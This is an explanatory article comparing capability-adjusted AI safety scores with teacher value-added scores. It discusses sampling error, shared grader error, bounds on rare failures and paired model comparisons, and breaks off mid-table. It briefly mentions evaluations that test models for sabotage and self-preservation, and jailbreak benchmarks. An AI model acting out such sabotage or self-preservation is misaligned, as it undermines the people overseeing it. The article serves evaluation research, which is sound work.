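# Whether unlimited fresh test items make residual AI safety scores reliable: the comparison with teacher value-added

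## Value-added scores, residual safety scores and reliability

A value-added score estimates a teacher's effect by measuring how far the teacher's students score above or below what their earlier test results predict. Many American states and school districts adopted these scores, and some used them in decisions about pay, tenure and dismissal. Critics objected that a teacher's score often changed too much from one year to the next to support such decisions. The usual explanation was that each class is a small sample of students.

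A residual safety score applies the same idea to AI models. It measures how far a model's safety score lies above or below what the model's general capability predicts. Software can now write test questions by the thousand, so these scores need not be limited by a shortage of questions, as teachers' scores were by a shortage of students. Whether that makes them reliable depends on which errors they contain and how many of those errors shrink as the test gets longer.

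### Value-added scores

Value-added scores come from regression, a method for finding the formula that best predicts one quantity from others. The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) describes the typical form, in which a regression predicts students' test scores from background variables, including earlier scores, with a term for each teacher. *Value-Added Modeling* (Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff, 2015) also describes a two-step version that is easier to follow. The analyst first fits one formula to all the students, ignoring who taught them, then subtracts each student's predicted score from the actual score and averages the differences over each teacher's class.

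Suppose the rule for a district is 10 points plus 0.8 times last year's score. A teacher with four students might have these results:

| Student | Last year | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| 2 | 60 | 58 | 57 | −1 |
| 3 | 70 | 66 | 72 | +6 |
| 4 | 80 | 74 | 76 | +2 |

The differences average +3, which is the teacher's value-added score. Another teacher has stronger students, who average 79 where the rule predicted 80. Her class's raw average is 14 points higher than the first class's, but her value-added score is −1. Because each class has only four students, one child's bad morning can change either score by a couple of points.

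Real models also control for characteristics such as poverty, language status and the make-up of the class. Even so, critics complained mainly that the scores were biased and unstable. On bias, Koedel and colleagues review two experiments that randomly assigned classes to teachers within schools. A teacher's earlier value-added score predicted the new students' results with coefficients between 0.70 and 1.04, where 1 means no bias on average, and chance could explain each coefficient's difference from 1. The experiments were too noisy to rule out fairly large biases, but they suggest the scores held real information. Instability is the complaint that matters for the comparison with AI.

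### Why researchers adjust safety scores for capability

A model can score higher on a safety test just because it is more capable. TruthfulQA, for instance, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A model that knows more facts will tend to avoid more of these misconceptions, whether or not its developer did anything to make it more honest.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far this problem extends. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety gains. They collected 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics, common-sense reasoning and medical knowledge. They rescaled each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1 so that differences in units would not give any test more weight. Then they computed the first principal component, the weighted sum of the twelve results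 that varies most across the models. This sum captured 70.8% of the variance in the results, and they used it as each model's capability score.

They next computed each safety benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capability score, which compares two rank orders and reaches 100% when they match exactly. Two benchmarks represented alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations rated by an AI, correlated with capability at 78.7%, and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, at 62.1%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Comparing the safety benchmarks with that average slightly exaggerates their overlap with capability, because the capability score combines twelve tests, which makes it less noisy than any one of them and means it tends to correlate better with everything. Even so,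 a correlation of 78.7% leaves little room for MT-Bench to measure anything besides capability.

The correlation with capability varied across benchmarks. It was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, but only 33.2% for a test of discrimination in decisions about people and −31.4% for resistance to human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). Sycophancy, the habit of repeating back the answer a user prefers, got worse as models became more capable, with a correlation of −66.8%. Ren and colleagues judged that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability.

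They wanted benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability, rather than a residual score, because researchers easily drop a rule to control for capability afterwards. They cited early work on image recognition, where safety metrics controlled for capability but later studies moved away from them. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) follows the approach they favoured by scoring honesty separately from factual accuracy. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 87.3% with accuracy and at −59.9% with honesty.

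In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. In part of their analysis, they adjusted for capability after testing by regressing safety ranks on a capability rank and using the residuals. Models of similar capability differed a good deal in safety. Nova-Lite and GPT-4o-mini have nearly the same published result on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science (42.0% and 40.2%). On AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, their safety scores were 0.76 and 0.31 on a scale where 1 is safest.

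In a wider panel of about 40 models, the developer's identity accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in one safety measure and more than half in another. Some of this may reflect unmeasured differences in capability, because each developer contributed only a few models and the capability measure covered static knowledge but not skill with tools. Still, it is hard to attribute gaps that large to capability alone.

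### The residual safety score

The score itself is a short formula:

R = S − (a + bC)

S is the model's safety score and C is its capability index, one number summarizing its results on many capability benchmarks. The expression a + bC is the capability line, the regression line that evaluators fit across models to predict S from C. The slope b gives the number of safety points that go with one more point of capability. Suppose evaluators have fitted the line 30 + 0.5C to a larger group of models, and three invented models score as follows:

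| Model | Capability C | Safety S | Predicted safety | Residual R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40 | 56 | 50 | +6 |
| Beech | 60 | 57 | 60 | −3 |
| Cedar | 80 | 71 | 70 | +1 |

Cedar's raw score is 15 points above Ash's, but the line predicted a gap of 20, so Ash has the higher residual. Beech's raw score is slightly higher than Ash's, but its residual is the lowest.

A single number for C is defensible because capability benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. Its capability index now draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models (Epoch AI, *Included benchmarks*). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that those for the same capability concept rank models consistently,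 while those for the same safety concept do not. The safety tests are not necessarily bad, since a concept like safety may have many dimensions. But without a common scale, S has to be the score on a particular test, and a residual from one test may not carry over to another.

A residual score also measures something narrower than whether a model is safe. A hospital choosing an assistant should care about S, because its patients do not benefit from a weak model having done well for its size. R is more useful for judging whether a developer's safety work achieved anything beyond what greater capability would have brought anyway, but it can mislead there too. Koedel and colleagues warn that the two-step method can over-correct. If the best teachers tend to get the strongest students, the prediction rule attributes some of the teachers' effect to the students' histories. Similarly, if the developers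 of the most capable models also put the most effort into safety, the slope b includes part of the effect of that effort.

### Where the comparison holds and where it is loose

The parts of the two systems line up like this:

| Teachers | AI models |
|---|---|
| Teacher | Model |
| Student | Item: one test question, request or task |
| Class in a given year | Test round |
| Students' earlier results | Model's capability index |
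| Value-added score | Residual safety score |

The comparison with teacher value-added is weakest on repeated measurement. A class cannot repeat the same year. Koedel and colleagues note that standard school data therefore cannot separate a real one-year change in teaching from measurement error, and that several tests of the same material on different days would help. Evaluators can run that experiment on a model at little cost. As long as the model does not change, they can give it the same items on another day, or the same items with a different grader (the rule, person or AI model that scores the responses).

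Evaluators can also avoid the sorting problem in teacher value-added by giving every model the same items. Principals and parents influence which students each teacher gets, and much of the dispute over bias in value-added scores concerned that sorting.

The prediction step is weaker for AI models than for teachers. A district predicts each student's score from that student's own history, using a rule fitted to thousands of students. Test items have no history, so the adjustment is made only once per model, using a line that may be fitted to only a few dozen models. Any error in S or C then passes into R.

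### Reliability, stability and error

McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues (2009), in *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates*, divide a teacher's score in one year into three parts, whose names also work for residual safety scores: a persistent effect that recurs every year, a non-persistent change specific to that year, and sampling error. Sampling error arises because the score is based on a finite sample of students (or test items), and it shrinks as the sample grows. The non-persistent part covers everything else that varies between years, from a disruptive student to a real change in the teaching.

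Write P, N and E for the variances of the persistent effect, the non-persistent change and the sampling error. Then:

Reliability = (P + N) / (P + N + E)

Stability = P / (P + N + E)

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the teachers or models measured. Stability is the share that reflects differences that last from one year or test round to the next. Under the assumptions of McCaffrey and colleagues, stability equals the correlation between scores in adjacent years. For their Florida mathematics teachers, this correlation was mostly between 0.2 and 0.7.

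If P = 4, N = 2 and E = 4, reliability is 0.6 and stability is 0.4. Doubling the number of students halves E, which raises reliability to 0.75 and stability to 0.5. As the number of students grows without limit, E approaches 0 and reliability approaches 1, but stability approaches only 4/6, or about 0.67, because a bigger class doesn't reduce changes from year to year.

Even the perfect reliability in that example is too optimistic, because the formula has no separate term for shared error. Shared error affects many or all of a model's items in the same direction, so it does not average out. Suppose an AI grader mistakes one model's curt refusals for failures and marks them down every time. If the same grader is used in every round, its mistake looks like a persistent trait of the model, and the formula includes it in the signal. If 1.5 of the 6 units of apparent signal came from such mistakes,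 true reliability could not exceed 4.5/6, or 0.75, however many items the evaluators added.

Researchers studying teachers recognised this early. McCaffrey and colleagues point out that unadjusted class averages would probably look very persistent, simply because the same teachers tend to get the same kinds of students each year. The American Statistical Association adds that several years of data reduce the standard error of a teacher's score but do not help if the model systematically scores that teacher's type of class too low.

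Some shared errors do not affect comparisons. If a grader takes five points off every model, the whole capability line drops by five and no residual changes. Rankings can change when there is an interaction, meaning that models respond differently to a test condition, as when a grader favours one model over another.

### A nearly free supply of items

Bloom, an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic, shows how easy it has become to produce test items. A researcher describes a behaviour, and AI agents invent scenarios that might provoke it, play the user and the software tools in each conversation, and score the result. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used the tool to test 16 models for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation. They built the four evaluations in only a few days and generated three suites of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour,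 about 19,200 conversations in all. McCaffrey and colleagues, by contrast, set their minimum at 15 students per teacher.

Bloom writes different scenarios on each run, so models are tested on fresh items that they have not seen in earlier tests. Anthropic cites this as an advantage over fixed tests, which can leak into the training data of later models. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) also generated 960 of its 1,072 scenarios for testing agents by automatic expansion. Two people independently reviewed 160 of these, agreed on whether a scenario passed in 147 cases, and flagged specific problems in 13. Such a review can catch a badly written scenario but is much less likely to catch a slant shared by all of them.

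The evidence is mixed on whether a nearly free supply of fresh items removes all the noise from a residual safety score or only the part that comes from having too few items. In one Bloom study of four Claude models, Anthropic found that changing the length of the conversations or the number of examples altered the measured rates of bias, but the same model scored as least biased each time. But Gupta and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions they had instructed to show an odd trait, and the measured gap depended heavily on which AI ran the conversations. For one trait, the gap was about six points with most of the AIs they tried and one point with GPT-5. Running more conversations with GPT-5 would have measured that one-point gap more precisely without bringing it any closer to six.

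## Why teachers' scores changed from year to year

The usual explanation for unstable value-added scores was small classes. In American RadioWorks' *Testing Teachers*, a public-radio documentary, researchers worried that an average class of 16 to 24 students leaves a lot of room for error in a yearly score. The programme cited a San Diego study in which 13% of the teachers whose students gained least one year were among those whose students gained most the next. Some critics, such as the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, also named changes in the kinds of students a teacher receives, other influences on learning inside and outside school, and tests that fit the teaching badly.

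Researchers have found that small samples caused a large part of the instability in teachers' scores, but much of the rest would have remained in a class of any size. Similarly, an AI evaluator with unlimited fresh items would not necessarily get stable scores.

### How much error a small group produces

Kane and Staiger (2002), in *Volatility in School Test Scores*, worked out the sampling error for elementary schools in North Carolina. They used the standard rule for the sampling variance of an average of n scores:

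Sampling variance = σ² / n

Here σ² is the variance among students in the same school. Kane and Staiger put the scores on a scale where the variance among all the state's students is 1. In mathematics, the variance among fourth-graders in the same school was 0.87, almost as large as the variance among all fourth-graders. A school with 68 students in the grade, the national average, would therefore have a sampling variance of 0.87/68, or about 0.013. The average scores of schools near that size had a total variance of about 0.09, so sampling error accounted for 14 or 15% of that variance.

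Reading gains measure how much the same students improved over a year, so they are closer to value-added scores. For gains, sampling variance made up about a third of the total variance. The sampling variance was smaller, at 0.005, but the total was only 0.015 because schools differ much less in how fast their students progress than in how high they score.

Errors of this size distort any ranking that mixes large and small groups. In a companion article, *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* (2002), Kane and Staiger studied the awards North Carolina gave each year to the 25 schools with the largest average gains. The smallest tenth of elementary schools were 23 times more likely to win than the largest tenth. Small schools were also overrepresented at the bottom of the ranking, where all but one of the elementary schools that the state sent assistance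 teams to were among the smallest 40%.

### Separating the sources of change in Florida

McCaffrey and colleagues wanted to know how much instability remained after accounting for sampling error. Using mathematics results from five large Florida districts from 2000/01 to 2004/05, they estimated the variances of lasting effects (P), one-year effects (N) and sampling error (E). They got E from the standard errors that the regression gives for each teacher's score. Nothing measures N directly, so they counted any movement in a teacher's scores between years beyond what the standard errors predicted as a one-year effect. They counted whatever a teacher's scores had in common across the years as the lasting effect.

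A simple product links stability to reliability:

Stability = Reliability × P / (P + N)

Reliability rises as classes get larger, but the fraction P / (P + N) stays the same because it compares lasting effects with one-year effects and excludes sampling error.

In Florida, sampling error made up roughly 30 to 60% of the variance in scores. Scores in adjacent years correlated at 0.2 to 0.5 for elementary teachers and at 0.3 to 0.7 for middle school teachers, who usually have more students. One-year effects made up 46 to 54% of the remaining variance for elementary teachers and 30 to 40% for middle school teachers, depending on the regression model.

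With a stability of 0.3, rankings change a lot from year to year. Suppose a district divides its teachers into fifths by score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about a third of the teachers in the bottom fifth will still be there the next year, while 24% will move up to the second fifth, 19% to the third, 15% to the fourth and 10% to the top. With a stability of 0.7, more than half would stay in the bottom fifth and only 1% would reach the top. The actual Florida rankings resembled the 0.3 case. About a third of the teachers in the top fifth stayed there the next year, and about one in ten fell to the bottom fifth.

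A more stable score is not necessarily a better one. McCaffrey and colleagues compared regression models using data from Dade County's middle schools. A model that predicted each student's result from the previous year's score produced a correlation of 0.67 between teachers' scores in adjacent years, while a model based on students' gains produced 0.37. The two models had almost the same sampling error, and teachers' real effects do not depend on which model is used, so neither explains the gap. The researchers concluded that a single earlier score missed some differences between students and that certain teachers got the stronger students every year, so part of the extra stability came from a bias that recurred each year.

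### The limit with unlimited students

With unlimited students per teacher, sampling error would disappear, but the correlation between one year's scores and the next could rise no higher than P / (P + N). For the Florida elementary teachers, one-year effects made up 46 to 54% of the variance left after sampling error, so the limit is between 0.46 and 0.54. For the middle school teachers, it is between 0.60 and 0.70.

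Dade County's elementary teachers can serve as a worked example. Under the model based on gains, their scores had a reliability of 0.708, and one-year effects made up 58.1% of the variance that was not sampling error. If the total variance is 100, then P = 29.7, N = 41.1 and E = 29.2, and stability is about 0.30. Doubling the number of students halves E to 14.6, which raises stability to 29.7/85.4, or 0.35. The same calculation for the county's middle school teachers gives the second row of this table:

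| Dade County teachers | Students as observed | Twice as many | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Middle school | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

If the district could have removed the one-year effects and kept its ordinary classes, the elementary figure would have been 0.50, which is better than the district could have achieved with unlimited students.

Rankings would still change at the limit. With a stability of 0.5 and normally distributed scores, about 44% of the teachers in the bottom fifth would stay there the following year, and about 4% would move to the top fifth. The limit also varied by district. Under the same model, it was about 0.27 for elementary teachers in Duval County and 0.54 in Orange County.

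Dan Goldhaber and Michael Hansen found a similar pattern in North Carolina. According to McCaffrey and colleagues, an early version of Goldhaber and Hansen's study reported significant variation from year to year even for teachers with many students. The later version, *Is It Just a Bad Class?* (2013), also found a component of teachers' performance that was stable over long periods, so Goldhaber and Hansen thought that selecting teachers on these scores could raise student achievement.

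A one-year effect may mean that a teacher really did teach better that year. McCaffrey and colleagues thought that much of the remaining variation reflected real changes in performance, and they noted that performance varies similarly in other occupations. In the studies they collected, baseball players' batting averages correlated at 0.32 to 0.48 from year to year, and insurance agents' sales at 0.22 to 0.63 from month to month. But the available records explained little of the change in teachers' effects. Experience, training and qualifications accounted for less than 1% of the variance in one-year effects for elementary teachers, and 2 to 7% for middle school teachers.

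The case for treating N as real change is weaker for AI models. A teacher can teach better one year than the next, but an AI model that nobody has altered stays the same. If its score changes between rounds by more than sampling error can explain, the cause must be how the evaluators ran or scored the test.

### Events that affect a whole class

Kane and Staiger's examples include a dog that barks outside while students take the test, a bad year for flu, one child who disrupts lessons, and a teacher who gets on especially well with a particular group. Each of these affects many students at once, so averaging over the students does not remove it, even in a large class.

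Kane and Staiger had no records of events such as barking dogs, so they estimated their total effect from how quickly the correlation between a school's scores in different years faded. Average gains in fourth-grade mathematics correlated at 0.41 from one year to the next. After that, the correlation fell by only about 20% with each further year, as one would expect if a school's lasting qualities change slowly, for example when teachers leave. At that rate, lasting qualities alone would have produced a correlation of about 0.8 after one year. They attributed the gap between 0.8 and 0.41, about 39% of the variance, to things that did not carry over even to the following year.

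That 39% includes sampling error, and it varied with school size. Non-persistent factors made up 56% of the variance in gains among the smallest fifth of schools and 34% among the largest fifth, which were roughly four times as big. For a medium-sized school, Kane and Staiger estimated that roughly half of the differences in gains were non-persistent. In their figures for reading gains, sampling error accounted for about a third, which by rough subtraction leaves about a sixth for one-time events. A teacher's score is probably more exposed to these events than a school's, because a school averages over several classes.

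Middle schools allow a more direct measurement, because many teachers there have several classes in the same year. A difference in results between two of a teacher's classes in the same year cannot come from a change in the teacher's skill from one year to the next. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, used this fact in a study of about 18 million test scores from a large urban school district between 1989 and 2009. After adjusting for students' earlier results and other characteristics, they split the rest of each score into a teacher effect, a shock shared by the class, and variation among individual students.

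For middle school mathematics, the standard deviations were 0.134 for teachers, 0.116 for class shocks and 0.466 for individual students. Squaring them gives variances of about 0.0180, 0.0135 and 0.217. Averaging over a class of 27, the average size in the data, reduces the student variance to 0.217/27, or about 0.0080. In a class that size, class shocks contribute more error than variation among individual students does.

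These figures imply that two such classes with the same teacher would correlate at about 0.46 in the same year:

0.0180 / (0.0180 + 0.0135 + 0.0080) ≈ 0.46

With unlimited students in each class, the last term disappears and the correlation rises to 0.57. In English the limit is 0.45. These limits may be too high, because the calculation assumes that shocks affect each class separately. If a noisy test day disturbed all of a teacher's classes, the calculation would attribute its effect to the teacher.

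Class shocks may also help explain why middle school teachers had more stable scores in Florida. When a teacher has four or five classes, a bad shock in one will often offset a good shock in another. McCaffrey and colleagues raised the less reassuring possibility that the stability came partly from how students were assigned. Middle schools often sort students into standard and advanced classes, and the same teachers may get the advanced ones every year.

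### When the test itself changes

The questions on a test can also favour one class over another. Suppose a teacher spends several weeks on fractions, and that year's test has many questions about fractions. Her students will do well. A larger class would not dilute the advantage, because every student in it takes the same test. If next year's test has more geometry, her score may drop even if she teaches the same way. McCaffrey and colleagues listed such a match between questions and teaching among the possible sources of one-year effects.

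Florida gave its students two mathematics tests, which allowed the researchers to check whether the choice of test affected the stability of teachers' scores. One was a state exam that counted toward school grades and students' promotion. The other was a version of the national Stanford test, which had no such consequences. With the same students and models, sampling error made up about 30% of the variance in teachers' scores from the state exam and about 43% in those from the Stanford test. Scores from the state exam were often no more stable, even though they contained less sampling error. In Palm Beach County, elementary teachers' scores correlated from year to year at 0.48 on the state exam and 0.30 on the Stanford test, but in Duval County the correlations were 0.16 and 0.30.

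Those correlations compare each test with itself a year later. They do not show whether two measures of mathematics would give the same teacher similar scores. *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Teacher Effect Estimates to Different Mathematics Achievement Measures* (Lockwood, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2006) found that teachers' scores could depend heavily on which measure the researchers used. Adding more students would not resolve such differences.

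### Averaging over several years

Districts used these scores to make decisions about individual teachers, and the decisions would often have been wrong. *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance* (Schochet and Chiang, 2013) estimated the likely error rates for teachers in the upper elementary grades. For comparisons between a teacher and the average, the error rate was about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three. The overall rates of false positives and false negatives were about 20% with one year and 10% with three.

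Extra years help more than extra students because each year brings a new class and a new test day, as well as a new sample. If one-year effects are unrelated from year to year, an average over T years has this stability:

Stability = P / (P + (N + E) / T)

T divides both N and E, whereas a larger class reduces only E. McCaffrey and colleagues applied the formula to their Florida data. On average across districts and models, it gave:

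| Years averaged | Elementary | Middle school |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Three years of ordinary classes thus made elementary scores slightly more reliable than a single year with unlimited students could. Chetty and colleagues' figures for middle school mathematics lead to the same conclusion. If a teacher's effect stays constant, three classes of 27, taught in different years, give a reliability of 0.71, compared with 0.57 for one class of unlimited size.

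Averaging a teacher's scores across years hides real changes in performance. Chetty and colleagues found that teachers' effects drift over time. In elementary mathematics, the results of two classes taught by the same teacher correlated at 0.43 when the classes were one year apart, but at only 0.25 when they were seven years apart. Because older results predict a teacher's current performance less well than recent ones, they weighted each past year by how well results from that long ago predicted the current year's results.

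They also shrank the scores toward the average. If a teacher's effect does not drift, the teacher's average result is multiplied by P / (P + (N + E) / T), which also measures the stability of an average. For example, if a middle school mathematics teacher's class of 27 scored 0.20 above prediction, the best estimate of the teacher's effect after one year is about 0.46 × 0.20, or 0.09. If the average is still 0.20 after three such years, the estimate rises to 0.14. Shrinkage stops a district from overreacting to one striking result, and it helps with small classes because their scores shrink the most. But if all the teachers have the same number of students and years, their scores shrink by the same proportion, so the ranking does not change.

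### What unstable scores could still predict

Scores that move around from year to year can still give accurate predictions on average. Chetty and colleagues tested this by looking at what happened when teachers changed schools or grades. Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes, and one of the teachers leaves. If the replacement's value-added is 0.3 higher, the grade's average should rise by a third of that, or 0.1. They made such forecasts using value-added estimates from other years, then compared them with the actual changes. The forecasts were off by 2.6% on average, which chance could explain, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the bias was 9.1%.

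This is good evidence that differences in the scores reflected real differences between teachers, but it does not show that any one teacher's score was precise. The forecasts were already shrunk toward the average to allow for noise, and errors about individual teachers can cancel out across thousands of staff changes.

Staiger and Kane (2013), in *Making Decisions with Imprecise Performance Measures*, argued that critics were looking at the wrong correlation. A principal deciding whether to keep a teacher wants to know about the teacher's long-term performance, and next year's score is only a noisy measure of that. If the errors in different years are independent and the teacher's underlying effect is constant, then:

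Correlation with career performance = √(correlation between two years)

A modest correlation of 0.36 between years therefore implies a correlation of 0.6 with career performance. Staiger and Kane checked the rule in three large districts, using teachers with six to nine years of scores. The correlations between single years ranged from 0.25 to 0.62, which implied career correlations of 0.50 to 0.78. The observed career correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.78. The match may look slightly closer than it should, because the career averages appear to include the year being tested, but a modest correlation between years still implies a stronger one with career performance.

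In one of the districts, 55% of the mathematics teachers in the bottom quarter after one year were also in the bottom quarter over their whole careers, 82% were below average, and only 5% were in the top quarter. Staiger and Kane added that a principal has to compare a weak teacher with the likely replacement, rather than wait for near certainty that the teacher is below average. They calculated that teachers in the bottom quarter after one year would typically do worse over their careers than a series of newly hired novices. If a district dismissed teachers only when it was 95% sure they were below average, it would keep some who had up to a 90% chance of doing worse than the novices.

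They also found that cumulative ratings were much steadier than yearly ones. Fewer than 1% of the teachers in the top quarter after one year had fallen to the bottom quarter on a two-year average. Some of that steadiness is automatic, since the first year makes up half of the two-year average. But a sensible principal would also use the data this way, adding each new year to what she already knew.

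Like the stability formula, the square-root rule does not account for an uncorrected advantage that recurs every year, such as unusually easy students. Such an advantage raises both the correlation between years and the apparent correlation with career performance.

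## Which errors shrink as items are added

A teacher gets perhaps 25 new students a year, but an AI evaluator can reduce sampling error by generating more items. This is the best argument for fresh items, and it is mathematically sound.

### The error in a pass rate

Suppose a model passes each item with probability p, and the grader records 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A pass lies 1 − p above the average and a failure lies p below it. Squaring these distances and weighting them by how often each result occurs gives the variance of one item's score:

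p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging over n independent items divides this variance by n, just as averaging over students did in Kane and Staiger's formula. The square root is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the one that unlimited items would give:

Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a pass rate of 90%, p(1 − p) is 0.09, so the standard error is 0.3/√n. That is 6 percentage points with 25 items and 0.3 percentage points with 10,000.

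To see what this does to reliability, suppose that the true pass rates of equally capable models have a standard deviation of 3 points, or a variance of 9. If sampling error were the only error, reliability would be 9 divided by the sum of 9 and the squared standard error:

| Items | Standard error (points) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
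| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.99 |

A test the size of a school class would mostly measure noise, while 10,000 items would make the score almost perfectly reliable.

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the number of items needed to compare two models. In one example, the difference between the models' scores on an item has a variance of 1/9, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That takes 969 items. Detecting a gap of 1 point would take nine times as many, or about 8,700. A teacher with 25 students a year would need almost 350 years to teach 8,700 students.

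### Rare failures

Safety evaluators often look for failures that are too rare to show up in a small test. If a model passes every item, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator knew the pass rate exactly. It is more useful to ask how high the failure rate could be without causing a failure in the test. If the model fails with probability f, the chance that it passes n independent items in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. To put the failure rate below f with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs enough items to bring this chance down to 5%:

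n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f

Kaur (2026) calculated in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that putting an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the failure rate takes 299 items without a failure, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. Doctors use the same approximation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons to remember that after n operations without a complication, the complication rate could still be as high as 3/n.

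Kaur compared eight published test suites with these requirements. Seven had enough items for a limit of 1 in 100, but the largest had only 2,100, too few for 1 in 1,000. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. A model that failed once in every 1,000 requests would have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

Generating items makes the stricter limit practical. The Bloom study ran 300 conversations for each model and behaviour, and ten times as many would have been enough for a limit of 1 in 1,000. Comparing two models takes more items. According to Kaur, an evaluator would need about 3,700 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. At a tenth of those rates, the evaluator would need roughly ten times as many. Even generated tests may be too small for the rarest failures, since a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes almost 300,000 items, three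 times what Kaur treats as a feasible maximum.

These numbers assume that the items are independent, so the evaluator would learn much less from 3,000 rewordings of the same 30 requests. They also include only the failures that the grader recognises. If the grader misses half of all failures, 3,000 clean results put the true failure rate below 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. More items would lower that limit, but it would always be twice as high as the evaluator believed.

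### Hard questions and inconsistent answers

A pass rate can change from one test to another because the questions are different or because the model answers the same question differently. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two. Data variance comes from the choice of questions, since some are harder than others. Prediction variance comes from randomness in the model's answers. Together they make up the total:

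Total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Suppose a model passes 90% of the items on each of two invented tests. On the first test, it always passes half of the items and passes each of the others 80% of the time. The prediction variance is 0 for the first half and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the second, which averages 0.08. Each half's pass rate is 0.1 from the mean, so the data variance is 0.01. On the second test, the model always passes 90% of the items and always fails the rest, so the prediction variance is 0 and the data variance is 0.09. Both tests have a total variance of 0.09, which is p(1 − p) for p = 0.9, so the standard error calculated earlier already includes both kinds of variance.

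The split matters when evaluators repeat a test. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is:

(data variance + prediction variance / K) / n

With 100 questions, repeating the test many times would cut the standard error from 3 points to 1 for the first test but would not reduce it for the second, because the model would give the same answers every time.

Real tests differ in the same way. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 models' results on three benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report (NIST AI 800-3) that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February. The agency's announcement, *New Report* (2026), describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered a repeated question more consistently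 on word problems about tables than on logic problems, but their performance varied more between questions on the word problems.

Rerunning a fixed set of questions neither reduces nor reveals data variance, because every run has the same mix of easy and hard questions. Sida Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and never change their answers. The second model would score two points higher on every rerun. But another 100 questions from the same source would typically move each score by about five points, so the two-point gap is weak evidence that the second model is better.

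New questions reduce both kinds of variance. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) makes this point using a similar formula, but concentrates on repeated answers because most benchmarks have a fixed set of questions. An evaluator who can generate new questions does not have that restriction, so fresh items reduce sampling error more than rerunning an old benchmark does.

### A fixed test or a wider population

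Whether data variance counts as an error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the questions in a particular test, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all similar questions. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a test like a driving theory exam with published questions, where learners are supposed to know those particular answers. Safety evaluators usually want generalized accuracy, because users' questions will differ from the ones in the test.

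If the second invented test has 100 questions and the model always passes the same 90, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, with a standard error of zero. Its generalized accuracy is also about 90%, but with a standard error of 3 points, because a different 100 questions might have included more that it fails. NIST notes that on the science test GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

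Keller and colleagues also estimated generalized accuracy using generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that estimates the AI models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. This gave narrower error margins than simple averages but required more assumptions about the data. Fresh items narrow the margins more directly, by sampling more of the population of questions.

But adding items does not widen the population they are drawn from. A generator can write a million requests and still miss some of the kinds that real users send. Kaur points out that a test without failures places no limit on the failure rate in actual use unless there is reason to think the test requests are like the real ones. The failures in actual use could all come from requests that the test almost never includes.

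### Giving every model the same items

A residual safety score compares models, so the error in the difference between two scores matters more than the error in either one. When two models answer the same items, the variance of the difference in their scores on an item is:

Variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive if the same items tend to be hard for the models. Sida Wang explains the benefit with exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, a difference in exam difficulty can't explain the ten-point gap, so the gap is stronger evidence that the second student is better.

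His example from AI testing is HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, he compares the standard error of the difference and the smallest gap that would be statistically significant at the 5% level. "Averaging" means that each model answers every problem many times.

| Method | Standard error (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
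|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 | 8 |
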